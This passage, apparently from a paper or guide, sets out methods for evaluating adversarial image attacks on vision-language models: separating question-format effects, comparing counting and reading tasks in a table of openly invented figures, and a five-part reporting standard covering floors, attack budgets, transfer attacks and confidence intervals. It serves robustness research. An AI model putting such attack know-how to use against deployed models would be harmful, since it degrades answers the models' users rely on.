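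To isolate the effect of question format, researchers could ask for the same fact about the same photograph in several ways. For the bakery, they could ask "Are there three bicycles?", "Are there 2, 3, 4 or 5 bicycles?" and "How many bicycles are there?". If an attack makes the model detect four bicycles, all three answers should be wrong. If the attack only hides the bicycles, accuracy should fall to about 50% on the first question, 25% on the second and the image-free score on the third. After correction, the losses should then be about equal. Any large remaining difference would come from the format, since the photograph and the ability tested are the same.

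Each question format should have its own attack, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps, because an image computed to stop a model from correctly answering "three" may do less harm when the question is yes/no.

### What to report

A study that compares tasks needs only a few more table columns than most papers include. The numbers below are invented and assume a test with 800 questions per task and one question per image.

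| Task | Image-free floor | Clean | Attacked | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop, with 95% interval | Loss above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 24% | 62% | 41% | 25% | 4% | 21 ± 3.4 | 55% |
| Reading | 3% | 58% | 33% | 26% | 1% | 25 ± 3.2 | 45% |

Reading has the larger drop in points, while counting has the larger loss above the floor. Both differences are uncertain. The 4-point difference between the drops has a margin of error of 4.7 points, and the interval for the loss above the floor must also account for sampling error in the floor. A researcher can estimate that interval by resampling the images with replacement a few thousand times and redoing the whole calculation each time.

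A reporting standard for such studies could have five parts:

- Floor: the score of each model in each category without the image, or with an unrelated one, using the same prompt and scoring as the attack test.
- Scores: clean and attacked accuracy for every category, with the numbers of questions and images. If there is also an average, the weights should stand beside it.
- Attack strength: the budget, the number of steps and the answer or feature under attack, with results at several budgets and with a longer search. At very large budgets, a plain grey image is a useful check. A transfer attack also needs the names of its source models, because it tends to do most harm to models that resemble them.
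- Intervals: paired intervals for each drop, adjusted for several questions about one image, and an interval for every difference between tasks that the study claims. The number of comparisons should be clear, including those that showed nothing.
- Results for each question: the clean, attacked and image-free answers and their scores. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image in this way, but treats a match only as indirect evidence that the model ignored the image, since a model may see two bicycles and also have guessed "two". With these records, other researchers can apply a different floor or scoring rule without repeating the attack.
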